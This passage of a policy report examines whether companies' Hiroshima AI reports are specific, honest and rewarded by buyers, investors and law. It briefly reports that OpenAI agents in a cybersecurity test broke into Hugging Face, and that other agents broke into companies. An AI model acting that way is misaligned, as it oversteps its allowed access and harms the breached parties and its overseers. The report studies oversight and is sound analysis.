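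Anthropic's answer contains nothing about testing, although a patient customer could learn a good deal by following it up. Most of the answers point to a part of the hub called *Voluntary Commitments*, where Anthropic describes, among other things, how it monitors models after release and how outsiders can report security flaws. A purchasing manager comparing ten suppliers may not look that far, and might wrongly conclude that Anthropic tests less than OpenAI does.

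KDDI's answer on testing seems to address a slightly different question. An auditor who discusses a checklist during planning can stop a bad idea early, but cannot discover how the finished system behaves. Elsewhere in the report, KDDI explains that it tests systems in an isolated environment before launch, and that its checklist suggests ways to test for each risk. A customer who read only the answer on testing would therefore underestimate how much testing KDDI does. The answer would still be of some use to a business considering buying an AI service from KDDI, because the business would know to ask for the test results.

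The consultancy does not develop AI, so it had no tests of its own to describe. It could have answered "not applicable", as it did to a later question on secure testing. Instead it named a product from AI & Partners, a firm whose expert network it belongs to. The recommendation may be sound, but it reads more like marketing than an account of the consultancy's own practice.

A customer could not use these answers to rank the four organisations by safety. The answers also differ in how easily another company could copy them, which matters because nobody verifies the claims. Almost any firm could write that its auditors use a checklist, but few could name a large group of outside testers and the document that describes their work.

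### What companies are willing to admit

Admissions are better evidence of honesty than descriptions of good practice, since a company gains nothing obvious by inventing a weakness. KDDI said that it had no programme to reward people who report flaws. It also said that it was researching ways to mark AI-made content but did not yet use any.

These were fairly safe things for KDDI to admit, since many other companies were in the same position. In its analysis of the first 20 reports, the OECD found that larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools but that adoption remained limited. KDDI was less direct about more sensitive matters. Asked whether it had a programme for detecting insider threats, it answered that it "detects threats through security monitoring". That might mean yes, or that the company monitors its networks but has no such programme.

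The German consultancy was more candid. Asked whether it used technical standards for marking AI-made content, it answered, "no, not yet. How can we find the standards?" It also had no infrastructure for sharing information about incidents. A very small firm has less of a reputation to protect, and this one may have sincerely hoped the OECD would help.

Anthropic does not admit to lacking a practice in any of its 39 answers. It may still have had gaps, since a company can avoid the subject without writing anything false by referring to another page. A careless reader could therefore think worse of KDDI for having answered directly. Participants told the OECD that ranking the reports could penalise honesty. The concern is reasonable, because a ranking that counted admitted weaknesses but ignored evasive answers would encourage companies to be evasive.

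### Did tick-boxes produce more specific answers?

Version 2.0 of the questionnaire has made it easier to count what organisations report. In its post of 1 December 2026, for example, the OECD counts the practices of the 26 reporting organisations that build or deploy AI agents.

| What the organisation reports about AI agents | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 |
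| How agents fit into risk management over a system's life | 16 |
| Assessments of the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach | 8 |

Six organisations that use agents reported no specific practice for identifying the risks. This is useful for customers to know, and they probably would not have learned it from the first questionnaire.

The smaller numbers further down the table could mean that organisations claim general practices more readily than they describe demanding ones, or that fewer organisations carry out the demanding ones. The numbers would look the same in either case. Being small does not always stop an organisation from reporting a demanding practice. One with fewer than ten employees reported that it checks which tools and connections each AI product can reach, and "what it could do without human action". That answer is more specific than many in the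 first round, but the organisation gave the detail in its own words, which a tick-box could not have captured.

The OECD argued in its post of 23 November that the new form makes reports easier to compare, but that does not mean companies gave more specific answers. Comparing all the old reports with all the new ones would not show whether they did, because 15 of the 31 organisations that reported by September had not reported before. It would be better to compare the answers of the 16 that filed in both rounds. Researchers could take a subject that appears in both questionnaires, hide the dates, and ask readers which answers contain more checkable facts. If the same companies became more specific on subjects that had gained boxes, but not on those that had kept an open question, the boxes would probably be the reason.

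### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

Specific answers are useful only if they are true, and the Hiroshima scheme is too new to have much of a record of whether companies' answers are. The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 are older and cover many of the same practices as the Hiroshima code, including testing before release, protecting model weights and marking AI-made content.

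In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments with a detailed rubric, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

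The study measured whether outsiders could see that a company was keeping its promises, and for many of the promises they could not. A score of zero therefore does not prove that a company broke its promise. For example, the companies had promised to invest in security, but one that guarded its model weights extremely well and published nothing about it would still score zero. Even a company worried about theft could publish the name of an outside auditor or the date of the last inspection without revealing much.

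Incident reporting has a similar problem. In April 2025, Anthropic answered every Hiroshima question about incidents, mostly by referring to its hub. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. It did find that the company regularly published accounts of people misusing its models and had promised to notify the American government if a model needed more than a stated level of protection. That promise is much easier to check than a general statement about sharing information because it specifies a recipient and a trigger, although the government would have to confirm that it had received the notice.

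Asked about secure testing, OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 report that its tests took place in environments that "meet high security standards", with restricted access and monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach does not show that the answer was false when OpenAI wrote it, since the company may have changed its testing arrangements in the intervening 15 months. But "high security standards" is too vague for a reader to tell whether the breach contradicts it. If OpenAI had written that it cut off test systems from the internet, for example, the breach would have shown whether it still did so.

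*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the governance research institute GovAI, lists how the public learned of this and other recent incidents. The information came from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents had broken into, and the AI companies themselves. Only information from the AI companies could appear in a Hiroshima report, and a report updated once a year will usually come too late to warn anyone.

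### When an outsider gets to look inside

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of how much readers can learn from a long, detailed document, because METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, later examined the evidence behind it. In its November 2026 review, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated how much AI progress at the company was speeding up.

METR, which had access to internal data for a separate assessment that month, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The pace of progress affects safety because it determines how soon a company needs stronger safeguards. Ordinary readers could not have corrected the August report from its 186 pages, because the relevant evidence was inside the company.

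The understatement may not have been deliberate. The speed of AI research is hard to measure, and a company may prefer a cautious estimate in good faith. But the cautious estimate understated a risk, and a customer could not have detected the problem from the report alone.

Outside review also has limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic can see. That is still better than trusting the company alone, because METR did not write the original report and was willing to criticise it. Anthropic also chose to give METR access. Companies that expect an embarrassing result are less likely to do so, and unchecked reports may therefore contain worse understatements than this one does.

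## Whether customers, governments as buyers and investors reward reporting

Companies hope that a public report will help them win contracts and investment, but there is little sign so far that it does. Japan started the Hiroshima process, but even its rules for buying generative AI give suppliers no explicit credit for a report. Some rewards may go unseen, because most customers never explain why they chose one supplier over another.

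### Japan's purchasing rules

Japan's central ministries must follow the Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026) when they buy generative AI. Most of the current version took effect on 1 September 2026. The guideline doesn't bind suppliers directly, so officials write its requirements into tender documents and contracts.

A government can require a document from suppliers, award points for it, or just mention it. A supplier without a required document normally loses the contract, while one without a scored document may still win on price or quality. A mention has no direct effect on who wins. The guideline has examples of each.

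| Weight | What it applies to | Operative words, translated from Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Choosing cloud services for confidential information from government security lists | "in principle" |
| Requirement | Being able to declare that the supplier follows the common principles in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | "basic item" |
| Scored preference | Output that suits Japan's language and culture | "optional additional item (bonus-point item)" |
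| Mention | The Hiroshima code of conduct | Background only: the G7 "formulated" it |

The guideline names the Hiroshima code and principles in its opening account of international work on AI, but the reporting framework does not appear there or in the checklist officials use to write tenders. According to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, the guideline's first edition of May 2025 also drew on the results of the Hiroshima process. The process may therefore have influenced what Japan asks of suppliers without giving them a commercial reason to report.

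The checklist has 33 requirements. Twenty apply in principle to every purchase, and seven apply only in certain cases, such as when the public will use the system. The other six can earn a bidder extra points:

- suiting Japan's language and culture
- taking care of the environment
- choosing or combining the best of several models
- letting users save and export their chats and prompt templates
- structuring input data well
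- giving the buyer enough information to confirm that no prompts or settings are hidden

The last of these rewards transparency, but only towards the buyer. A supplier can earn the points without publishing anything.

A supplier could probably still use a Hiroshima report as evidence for one basic item, which requires it to apply AI governance when it develops and runs the system. The checklist suggests documents that show how the organisation approaches this, so an internal policy shown only to the ministry would probably qualify too. For the declaration about the AI Guidelines for Business, the suggested evidence is a separate Japanese checklist, so a supplier that had already completed the Hiroshima questionnaire might have to answer similar questions again.

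Most of the requirements also cover details that a company-wide report rarely contains. Only the first five are about the supplier as an organisation, while the other 28 are about how it develops and runs the system or what the system does. For instance, the supplier must be able to name the model version it uses, limit harmful output and make it reasonably easy to switch to another vendor.

The security lists in the table, mainly the Information system Security Management and Assessment Program (ISMAP), can help suppliers win government contracts when a government considers them when buying. It is hard for a ministry to use a cloud service for confidential information if the service is not on an approved list, though a listed service must also meet the AI guideline's own requirements. The OECD's list of Hiroshima reporters gives companies no comparable access to government contracts.

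Japan also uses AI purchasing to pursue other policies. The guideline instructs officials to evaluate digital start-ups under a scheme meant to give them more chances to win public contracts. The government could presumably have officials favour reporting companies in a similar way.

The Digital Agency's *Second Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* records a suggestion, made at a meeting on 13 January 2026, that Japanese rules on information about training data should make clear how they relate to the Hiroshima reporting framework. This was meant to keep Japanese and international rules compatible. It could reduce some duplicate work, but it would not favour companies that report over their competitors. The board's secretariat presented its plans for revising the procurement checklist at the same meeting, but the checklist that the government approved in June has no link to the framework.

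A Hiroshima report may still have helped a company win a Japanese government contract. Officials may add their own requirements to the checklist, and those who score bids on quality as well as price may reflect the requirements in the scoring. A ministry could therefore reward a report in a particular tender, or a report could impress an official without earning any points. But a supplier deciding whether to report can't count on either.

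### What other governments ask for

Governments often use their purchasing power to influence how companies behave. In a 2025 survey for the OECD's *Responsible Business Outlook 2026*, 41 governments reported at least one measure to promote responsible conduct through their own economic activities, which include purchasing, state-owned companies and export credits. The survey did not assess whether these measures worked, and it covered business conduct in general rather than AI reporting specifically.

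When buying AI, governments have mostly asked about the particular system or contract. In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies what to obtain when they buy large language models. Its list includes an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card, but not a Hiroshima report. The European Union's model contract clauses for AI, which are optional for public buyers, set out duties such as managing the system's risks and supplying technical documentation.

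Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires government departments to assess the likely impact of an automated decision system before using it. British procurement guidance suggests questions officials can ask bidders about whether they used AI to write their tender and whether they will use it to deliver the service. A Hiroshima report might give buyers some background, but they would still need answers about the system or service on offer.

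Bogen and colleagues found no public buyers that favour companies for reporting. This is weak evidence that none exist, because public bodies publish tenders in many languages and on many websites, and a scoring rule may appear only in an attachment. A systematic search of AI tenders since February 2025 would be much better evidence than the general rules.

### How a business customer assesses a supplier

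A business that buys AI usually first decides how much harm a bad choice could do. A tool that drafts advertisements may get only a brief check, but one that reads medical records will probably go to security, privacy and legal specialists, who send the supplier a questionnaire and ask for supporting documents. They may then test the product, negotiate the contract, and repeat some of the checks when the contract comes up for renewal.

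Most companies keep these questionnaires private, but Japan's public checklist gives an idea of how specific they can be. The evidence it suggests ranges from benchmark results to procedures for handling incidents. It also suggests that suppliers keep system cards, model cards and data cards so that someone can later check how the system works. A separate contract checklist covers who owns the system's output and what the supplier may do with the buyer's data.

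A Hiroshima report can contribute something to most stages of such an assessment, but it rarely replaces a document the buyer would otherwise request.

| What the buyer wants | What a Hiroshima report can contribute | What the buyer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a security questionnaire | Reusable text on access controls, incidents and responsibilities | Details of the product and how it will handle the buyer's data |
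| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A description of how the company manages AI | An outside auditor's decision |
| A system card | An account of general testing methods, or a link to the card | Test results and known limits of the product on offer |
| A trial on the buyer's own data | Ideas about which risks to test | The results |
| Contract terms | Public statements to turn into obligations | A promise to this buyer and a remedy if the supplier breaks it |

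The report could still save the supplier work. If 200 customers a year ask similar questions and the report saves half an hour on each questionnaire, the supplier saves 100 hours. That might cover the cost of reporting even if no customer prefers suppliers that report. However, the supplier could save the same time by privately sending customers a set of standard answers.

Public reports are most useful to buyers who can't demand individual answers, but those buyers may also be handling less sensitive information. Japan's guideline generally bars ministries from entering confidential information into services open to anyone who accepts the standard terms. The more sensitive the information, the more likely a ministry is to negotiate an individual contract, which lets it ask its own questions.

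### A certificate as a rival signal

Reports also compete with certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and impacts, carrying out internal audits and correcting problems. A company can hire an independent certification body to check whether it meets the requirements. A certificate normally lasts three years, with further audits during that time.

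For a purchasing department, a certificate has two large advantages over a Hiroshima report. Someone outside the company has checked the evidence, and the result fits on a page. A buyer can ask twenty suppliers in a questionnaire whether they hold the certificate and compare the answers in minutes. Comparing twenty Hiroshima reports would take days and still wouldn't show which ones were accurate.

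The certificate has weaknesses too. It shows that a company has a system for managing AI, not that a particular model is safe. It may apply to only part of the business, so a careful buyer has to check what it covers. The company usually keeps the detailed audit findings confidential, whereas anyone can read a Hiroshima report and look for contradictions. Certification also costs money, which makes it harder for small companies to obtain but gives customers some reason to take it seriously.

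A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and also file a Hiroshima report, and the work for the certificate should make the report easier. After an audit, staff already know who is responsible for what and where the documents are, so filling in the Hiroshima questionnaire takes less time. But the report may also benefit the company less, because customers who accept the certificate have fewer questions left. IBM, which has never filed a Hiroshima report, obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its Granite models in 2025, and a report might add little if its customers are satisfied with that.

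Certification to the standard does not qualify companies for public contracts everywhere either. Japan's procurement checklist gives no points for it, and a certificate would probably serve there as one more piece of evidence about governance. Private buyers' interest in the standard is likely to vary a lot by industry. A bank, for example, is likely to care more than a small design studio because it has to satisfy regulators.

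### Would anyone notice if reports won contracts?

Purchasing committees seldom publish their reasoning, and a losing bidder may never find out why it lost. Even the winner may not know whether the customer read its report. The lack of public examples therefore doesn't show that reporting goes unrewarded.

Among companies that sell to other businesses, Microsoft and Salesforce have renewed, but AI21 Labs, KYP.ai and Milestone have not. This is weak evidence that some suppliers benefited too little to see renewal as urgent. They may have had other reasons, such as a shortage of staff, and three companies are too few for a firm conclusion.

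A supplier could test whether its Hiroshima report helps it win contracts by linking to the report in a random half of its bids and comparing the win rates of the two halves. Suppose it makes 400 bids a year and normally wins 20% of them. With 200 bids in each group, the win rate with the link would have to rise to about 28% before the difference clearly stood out from chance. A smaller improvement could still be worth a lot of money, but several suppliers would have to pool their results to detect it.

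Asking customers whether they value transparency is easy, but their answers may not predict what they buy. A purchasing manager may say that transparency matters a great deal and then choose the cheapest product. Researchers would learn more by asking which documents the buyers opened before their last three AI purchases, and whether any of those documents changed the decision.

### Investors lack a way to compare companies

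Investors could also reward reporting, by offering better terms to companies that manage risk well or by pressing others to disclose more. *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* (Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and Walker, OECD, 2026) argues that investors increasingly care about AI governance but struggle to tell which companies manage risks well and which are "merely making promises". It says investors lack a common language, disclosure framework or set of comparable indicators for judging this consistently.

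The post appeared on 12 October 2026, 20 months after the Hiroshima framework opened, on the OECD website that promotes the framework. Its authors wrote in their own names and drew on an expert meeting held that June. But they are close enough to the OECD that they would probably have noticed if many investment firms had adopted the Hiroshima framework. Since they see no common disclosure framework for investors, the Hiroshima framework has evidently not become one.

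In 2025, 61% of all venture capital went to AI firms, according to the same post, and this helps explain why. Those firms raised a great deal of money without a common standard for disclosing risk. Investors competing for a share in a promising start-up are in a poor position to insist on extra reports. A venture capital fund, like a large customer, can also ask for confidential documents before it invests, so it may learn little new from a public report.

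Shareholders in listed companies depend more on what those companies publish, and some have asked them to publish more. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, put forward shareholder proposals for Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines they had adopted for it. Both proposals failed, but they won 37.5% of the votes at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix, which are high shares for proposals that the companies' boards opposed.

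The votes show that many shareholders want information about AI, but Hiroshima reports did not exist yet, so the votes are not evidence of demand for them. Shareholders also want general reports on AI for different reasons. A pension fund might worry about lawsuits and a union more about jobs, and the Hiroshima questionnaire covers only some of these concerns.

### Could share prices show a reward?

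If investors value reporting, a company's share price might rise when it publishes a report. Economists usually look for such effects with an event study, which compares the price change around an announcement with the change expected from the wider market. This method is difficult to apply to Hiroshima reports because much of their content was already public, the OECD has released many of them in batches, and large technology companies produce other news almost every day.

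A study that found no effect of reporting on share prices would rule out only an implausibly large reward. Suppose 15 listed companies publish reports, and each share price typically moves 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market. If those movements are independent, the average for the group has a standard error of about 0.4%, so only an effect of roughly 0.8% or more would be clearly visible. For a company worth $3 trillion, that is $24 billion, far more than anyone could reasonably expect it to gain from answering a questionnaire.

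Investors' reactions to bad news would be easier to study. Researchers could compare how far share prices fell after AI incidents at companies with specific disclosures and at companies with vague ones. If investors trusted the companies with specific disclosures more, those companies' shares might fall less. But companies with better disclosures may also have better safeguards or more loyal customers, so even a clear difference would not prove that the disclosures limited the fall.

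Ordinary financial reporting gives little reason to expect investors to react strongly. If shareholders severely punished vague disclosure, companies would probably have written more about AI risk in the annual reports that Jaworski studied.

### Insurers and lenders

Insurers have reason to care how a company manages AI, because they pay when things go wrong. To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how often customers will claim and for how much. Hiroshima reports describe precautions but rarely give error rates. Only 44 organisations have reported, so it would also be very hard to tell whether they suffer fewer losses than other companies.

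An insurer can also get better information directly, by requiring confidential answers before it offers a policy. It may be able to refuse a claim if those answers are false, which gives companies a much stronger reason to be truthful than the risk of removal from an OECD web page. Some insurers may also pay for an inspection. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard and audits.

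Lenders have less reason to look closely at a company's AI safeguards unless a failure could stop the company from repaying its loan. A bank could offer a lower interest rate to a company that improved its safeguards, as some banks do for borrowers that meet environmental targets. But the loan agreement would need a target that both sides could check, such as passing an outside audit by a certain date. A Hiroshima report could show that the company had answered the questions on time, but the bank would learn very little from that about the risk to its money.

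## How law and the prospect of law change the decision to report

No law requires a Hiroshima report, but law can still affect whether a company files one. A company may report because it hopes legislators will then decide not to regulate it, or because a regulator treats volunteers more leniently. Legal duties may mean that the company has already written many of the answers, or that readers have less need for them. Its lawyers may also advise against publishing anything that a regulator could later call false.

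### Acting first to head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why firms restrain themselves before the law requires it. The public has to organise and campaign to get a law, which takes time and money. If firms voluntarily do enough of what the law would require, campaigning for the rest is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose a strict AI disclosure law would be worth 100 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 30. If companies publish nothing, the public campaigns and ends up 70 better off. If companies voluntarily publish information worth 70, the law would add only 30, which only matches the cost of campaigning, so the public has no reason to campaign. The public ends up 70 better off either way, but the companies avoid disclosing the rest, which is probably the part they least want to reveal.

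How much companies must publish to prevent a law depends on how easily the public could get one. If a scandal cut the cost of campaigning to 10, companies would have to publish information worth 90. If campaigning cost more than 100, they could publish nothing. They would also have no reason to publish to prevent a law that was certain to pass anyway. Companies should therefore volunteer most when a law would be easy to get but is not yet certain.

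The Hiroshima framework is a poor tool for preventing legislation. Few members of the public know the reports exist, and nobody checks them, so they are unlikely to satisfy anyone who wants a law. Each company also has a reason to leave reporting to others, since companies that don't take part would also benefit if no law passed. That problem is smaller when a few large companies can make a deal together.

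Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made such a deal at the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess those controls, and a board committee to read the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Meta, Nvidia and xAI have never filed a Hiroshima report, so companies that don't answer an OECD questionnaire may still sign an agreement when the president asks.

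The accord partly fits the theory. Americans were worried about AI, and opposition to data centres had spread across both parties. The text also suggests that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A company that expects a law eventually would rather see Congress adopt steps the company has already agreed to.

But the threat of a federal law was not obviously strong. Earlier the same day, President Trump had promised not to limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* interpreted the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Lyon's *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) offers a different model that may fit this case better. In this model, governments sometimes turn to voluntary agreements because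 political opposition has already ruled out anything stronger. Companies then have little regulation to forestall, and sign because the agreement costs them little and brings good publicity.

The companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had previously committed to them, which also suggests that they gave up little by agreeing. The external audits could be a real concession, depending on what the auditors may see and publish. Nobody knows what Congress would have passed without the accord, so we can't tell whether the companies prevented any legislation.

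### What signing the EU's code gains a company

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe to document their models and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

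A company can meet these duties in its own way or sign the code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives simpler dealings with the regulator as the main benefit of signing. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for example in a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the code's. Companies that don't sign may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

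In the first year, the European Commission's AI Office would also treat signatories as acting in good faith, and help them comply, if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission could begin to enforce the duties with fines. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

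The Hiroshima framework has no equivalent of any of this.

| | Signing the EU code | Being covered by the AI Act without signing | Filing a Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance with the Act | Follow the code | Prove it by other means | The report does not count as proof |
| Attention from the regulator | Focused on adherence to the code | Possibly more questions and model evaluations | No promised change |
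| Main reader of the evidence | The AI Office | The AI Office | Anyone |
| If the company stops taking part | It must prove compliance another way | Not applicable | It may lose its listing |

Many of the companies that build important models signed the code. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the list does not explain the lower number.

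xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta did not sign the code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that month that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission says the code adds no obligations. Both are partly right, because the code cannot bind a company that refuses to sign, but it turns broad legal duties into specific measures, and the Commission suggests that companies outside it use those measures as a yardstick.

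Google had similar worries, including that the code could expose trade secrets and slow the release of new models, but it signed anyway. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories.

The 11 eligible developers in the 2025 transparency index allow a rough comparison between the EU code and the Hiroshima framework. Seven signed the whole EU code. Five filed a Hiroshima report in the first round, and three have filed one under version 2.0. IBM, Mistral and Writer signed the code but have never filed a Hiroshima report, while AI21 Labs filed a report but did not sign the code.

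A legal benefit seems to attract companies that a listing on a website does not. But signing the code requires only a form and an executive's signature, whereas a company reporting under the Hiroshima process has to publish dozens of answers. The AI Act also requires companies to do most of the underlying work whether or not they sign. A company that signs is choosing how to comply with a law, so its decision is weak evidence that it would do the same work without one.

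### When the law already asks the same questions

In June 2026 the French AI safety group CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the AI Act and its code. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules cover, and 58% of those align strongly or partly with the rules. That is about 46% of the whole questionnaire. Even a company that complies with the EU rules therefore has to write or adapt more than half the answers.

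Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, points out that the OECD's AI principles influenced both the Hiroshima code of conduct and many proposed AI laws, which helps explain why the two overlap.

Complying with the law can make voluntary reporting less work, which should bring in more companies, but it can also remove the internal benefit of reporting. If the AI Act has already required a company's engineers and lawyers to agree on who handles incidents, they won't need to fill in a Hiroshima questionnaire to reach that agreement.

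The earlier example of a market with products rated from 0 to 100 shows how the two effects can cancel out. If half the buyers read reports, reporting costs 10, and the internal benefit is 5, then firms with products rated above 20 report. If existing legal work covers 46% of the report at no extra cost, the cost of reporting falls to 5.4, and nearly every firm reports as long as the internal benefit stays at 5. If that benefit disappears, the threshold is about 22, close to the original 20. These numbers are illustrative, and "partial" alignment would save less than the calculation assumes.

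The savings also go mostly to companies that need them least. The rules for general-purpose models apply to the firms that provide those models, many of which have large legal departments. A ten-person firm that builds a product on someone else's model may have little compliance paperwork to reuse.

European participation gives little sign that the AI Act has made a difference. The number of reporters based in the EU rose from four in the first round to 13 under version 2.0, but all the growth came from France, even though the Act applies in every member state.

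**State laws in America.** California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks.

| Law | Main companies covered | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, with most duties falling on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
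| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers, defined much as in California | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

These laws are more likely than the EU rules to make a Hiroshima report redundant, because they require companies to publish documents. A customer who wants to know how OpenAI handles catastrophic risks can read its framework instead. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers more topics, but a customer worried about a dangerous model may not care about the others.

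So far, California's law doesn't seem to have changed much about which companies report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google filed second Hiroshima reports after it took effect, so they evidently did not regard the new legal documents as a substitute. Meta and xAI, which are also the kind of large developer the law targets, have not filed a first report, even though they have to write much of the material anyway.

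The state laws may not last in their present form. The White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. A company unsure which documents it will have to publish next year has some reason to delay publishing a voluntary report.

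Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The act requires companies to cooperate with government AI policy but sets no fines for those that don't. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance. It must also draw up guidelines in line with international norms, which gives officials a legal basis for promoting the principles behind the Hiroshima process.

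The act does not oblige anyone to file a Hiroshima report, and it came too late to explain the first seven Japanese reports, which arrived by April 2025. It may make a ministry's request harder to ignore. But slightly fewer Japanese organisations have reported under version 2.0 than in the first round, so there is no sign yet that the act has increased participation.

### Voluntary statements can create liability

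In the United States, the law on deception applies to what a company publishes in a report, even when the report is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably, and if it matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

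The FTC has used this power against false claims about voluntary schemes. Under the optional Safe Harbor scheme, American companies could certify each year that they protected Europeans' personal data according to agreed principles. In January 2014, the FTC settled with 12 companies that had let their certification lapse but still claimed to take part. A company that advertised its Hiroshima listing after missing the yearly update could run a similar risk.

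False answers in a Hiroshima report might be harder to pursue. The FTC would have to show that the answer was likely to mislead customers and affect what they bought, and most customers never see the report. The case would be stronger if the company's sales team had sent customers the report. A vague answer is safer for the company than a specific one because it is harder to disprove.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically obtains an order restricting the company's conduct for 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. California's law is tougher on frontier developers. It forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A Hiroshima report could contain statements that this law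 covers.

Liability can make reports more credible, because it gives dishonest companies more to lose. But honest companies also face some risk, because a description that was accurate in April may be wrong by July if a team changes how it tests models, and the company may not update the report until the following spring. A cautious lawyer could make every answer vaguer or recommend that the company not take part.

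The FTC's current investigation will show how much attention it pays to companies' safety claims. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) gives more details from Curi's Axios article, most of which came from a person familiar with the investigation. The agency sent the demands, each more than 50 pages long, on 14 October. They covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and the FTC also planned to legally compel executives to answer questions.

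Marketing materials would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The agency had already asked about such claims in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies that offer chatbots to explain, among other things, how they used disclosures and advertising to describe the products' capabilities and risks. But there is no public evidence that the 2026 demands mention Hiroshima reports. The FTC has not accused either company of deception in this investigation, and a subpoena is only a way to gather evidence.

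If the investigation makes companies cautious, OpenAI and Anthropic might give fewer checkable details in next year's reports than they did in 2026, or not report at all. If companies that received no subpoena changed in a similar way, that would suggest either that the whole industry had become cautious or that something else had caused the change.

### The American testing scheme

In June 2026 the US government announced a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release. It is hard to judge how voluntary the scheme is, because the government soon showed how much power it had over companies that might refuse.

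*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to design a framework with AI developers. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, so the administration had considered compulsion and then dropped it.

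Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). For a product with steady sales, 18 days is about 5% of a year's revenue, not counting later losses from customers who switch permanently to a competitor.

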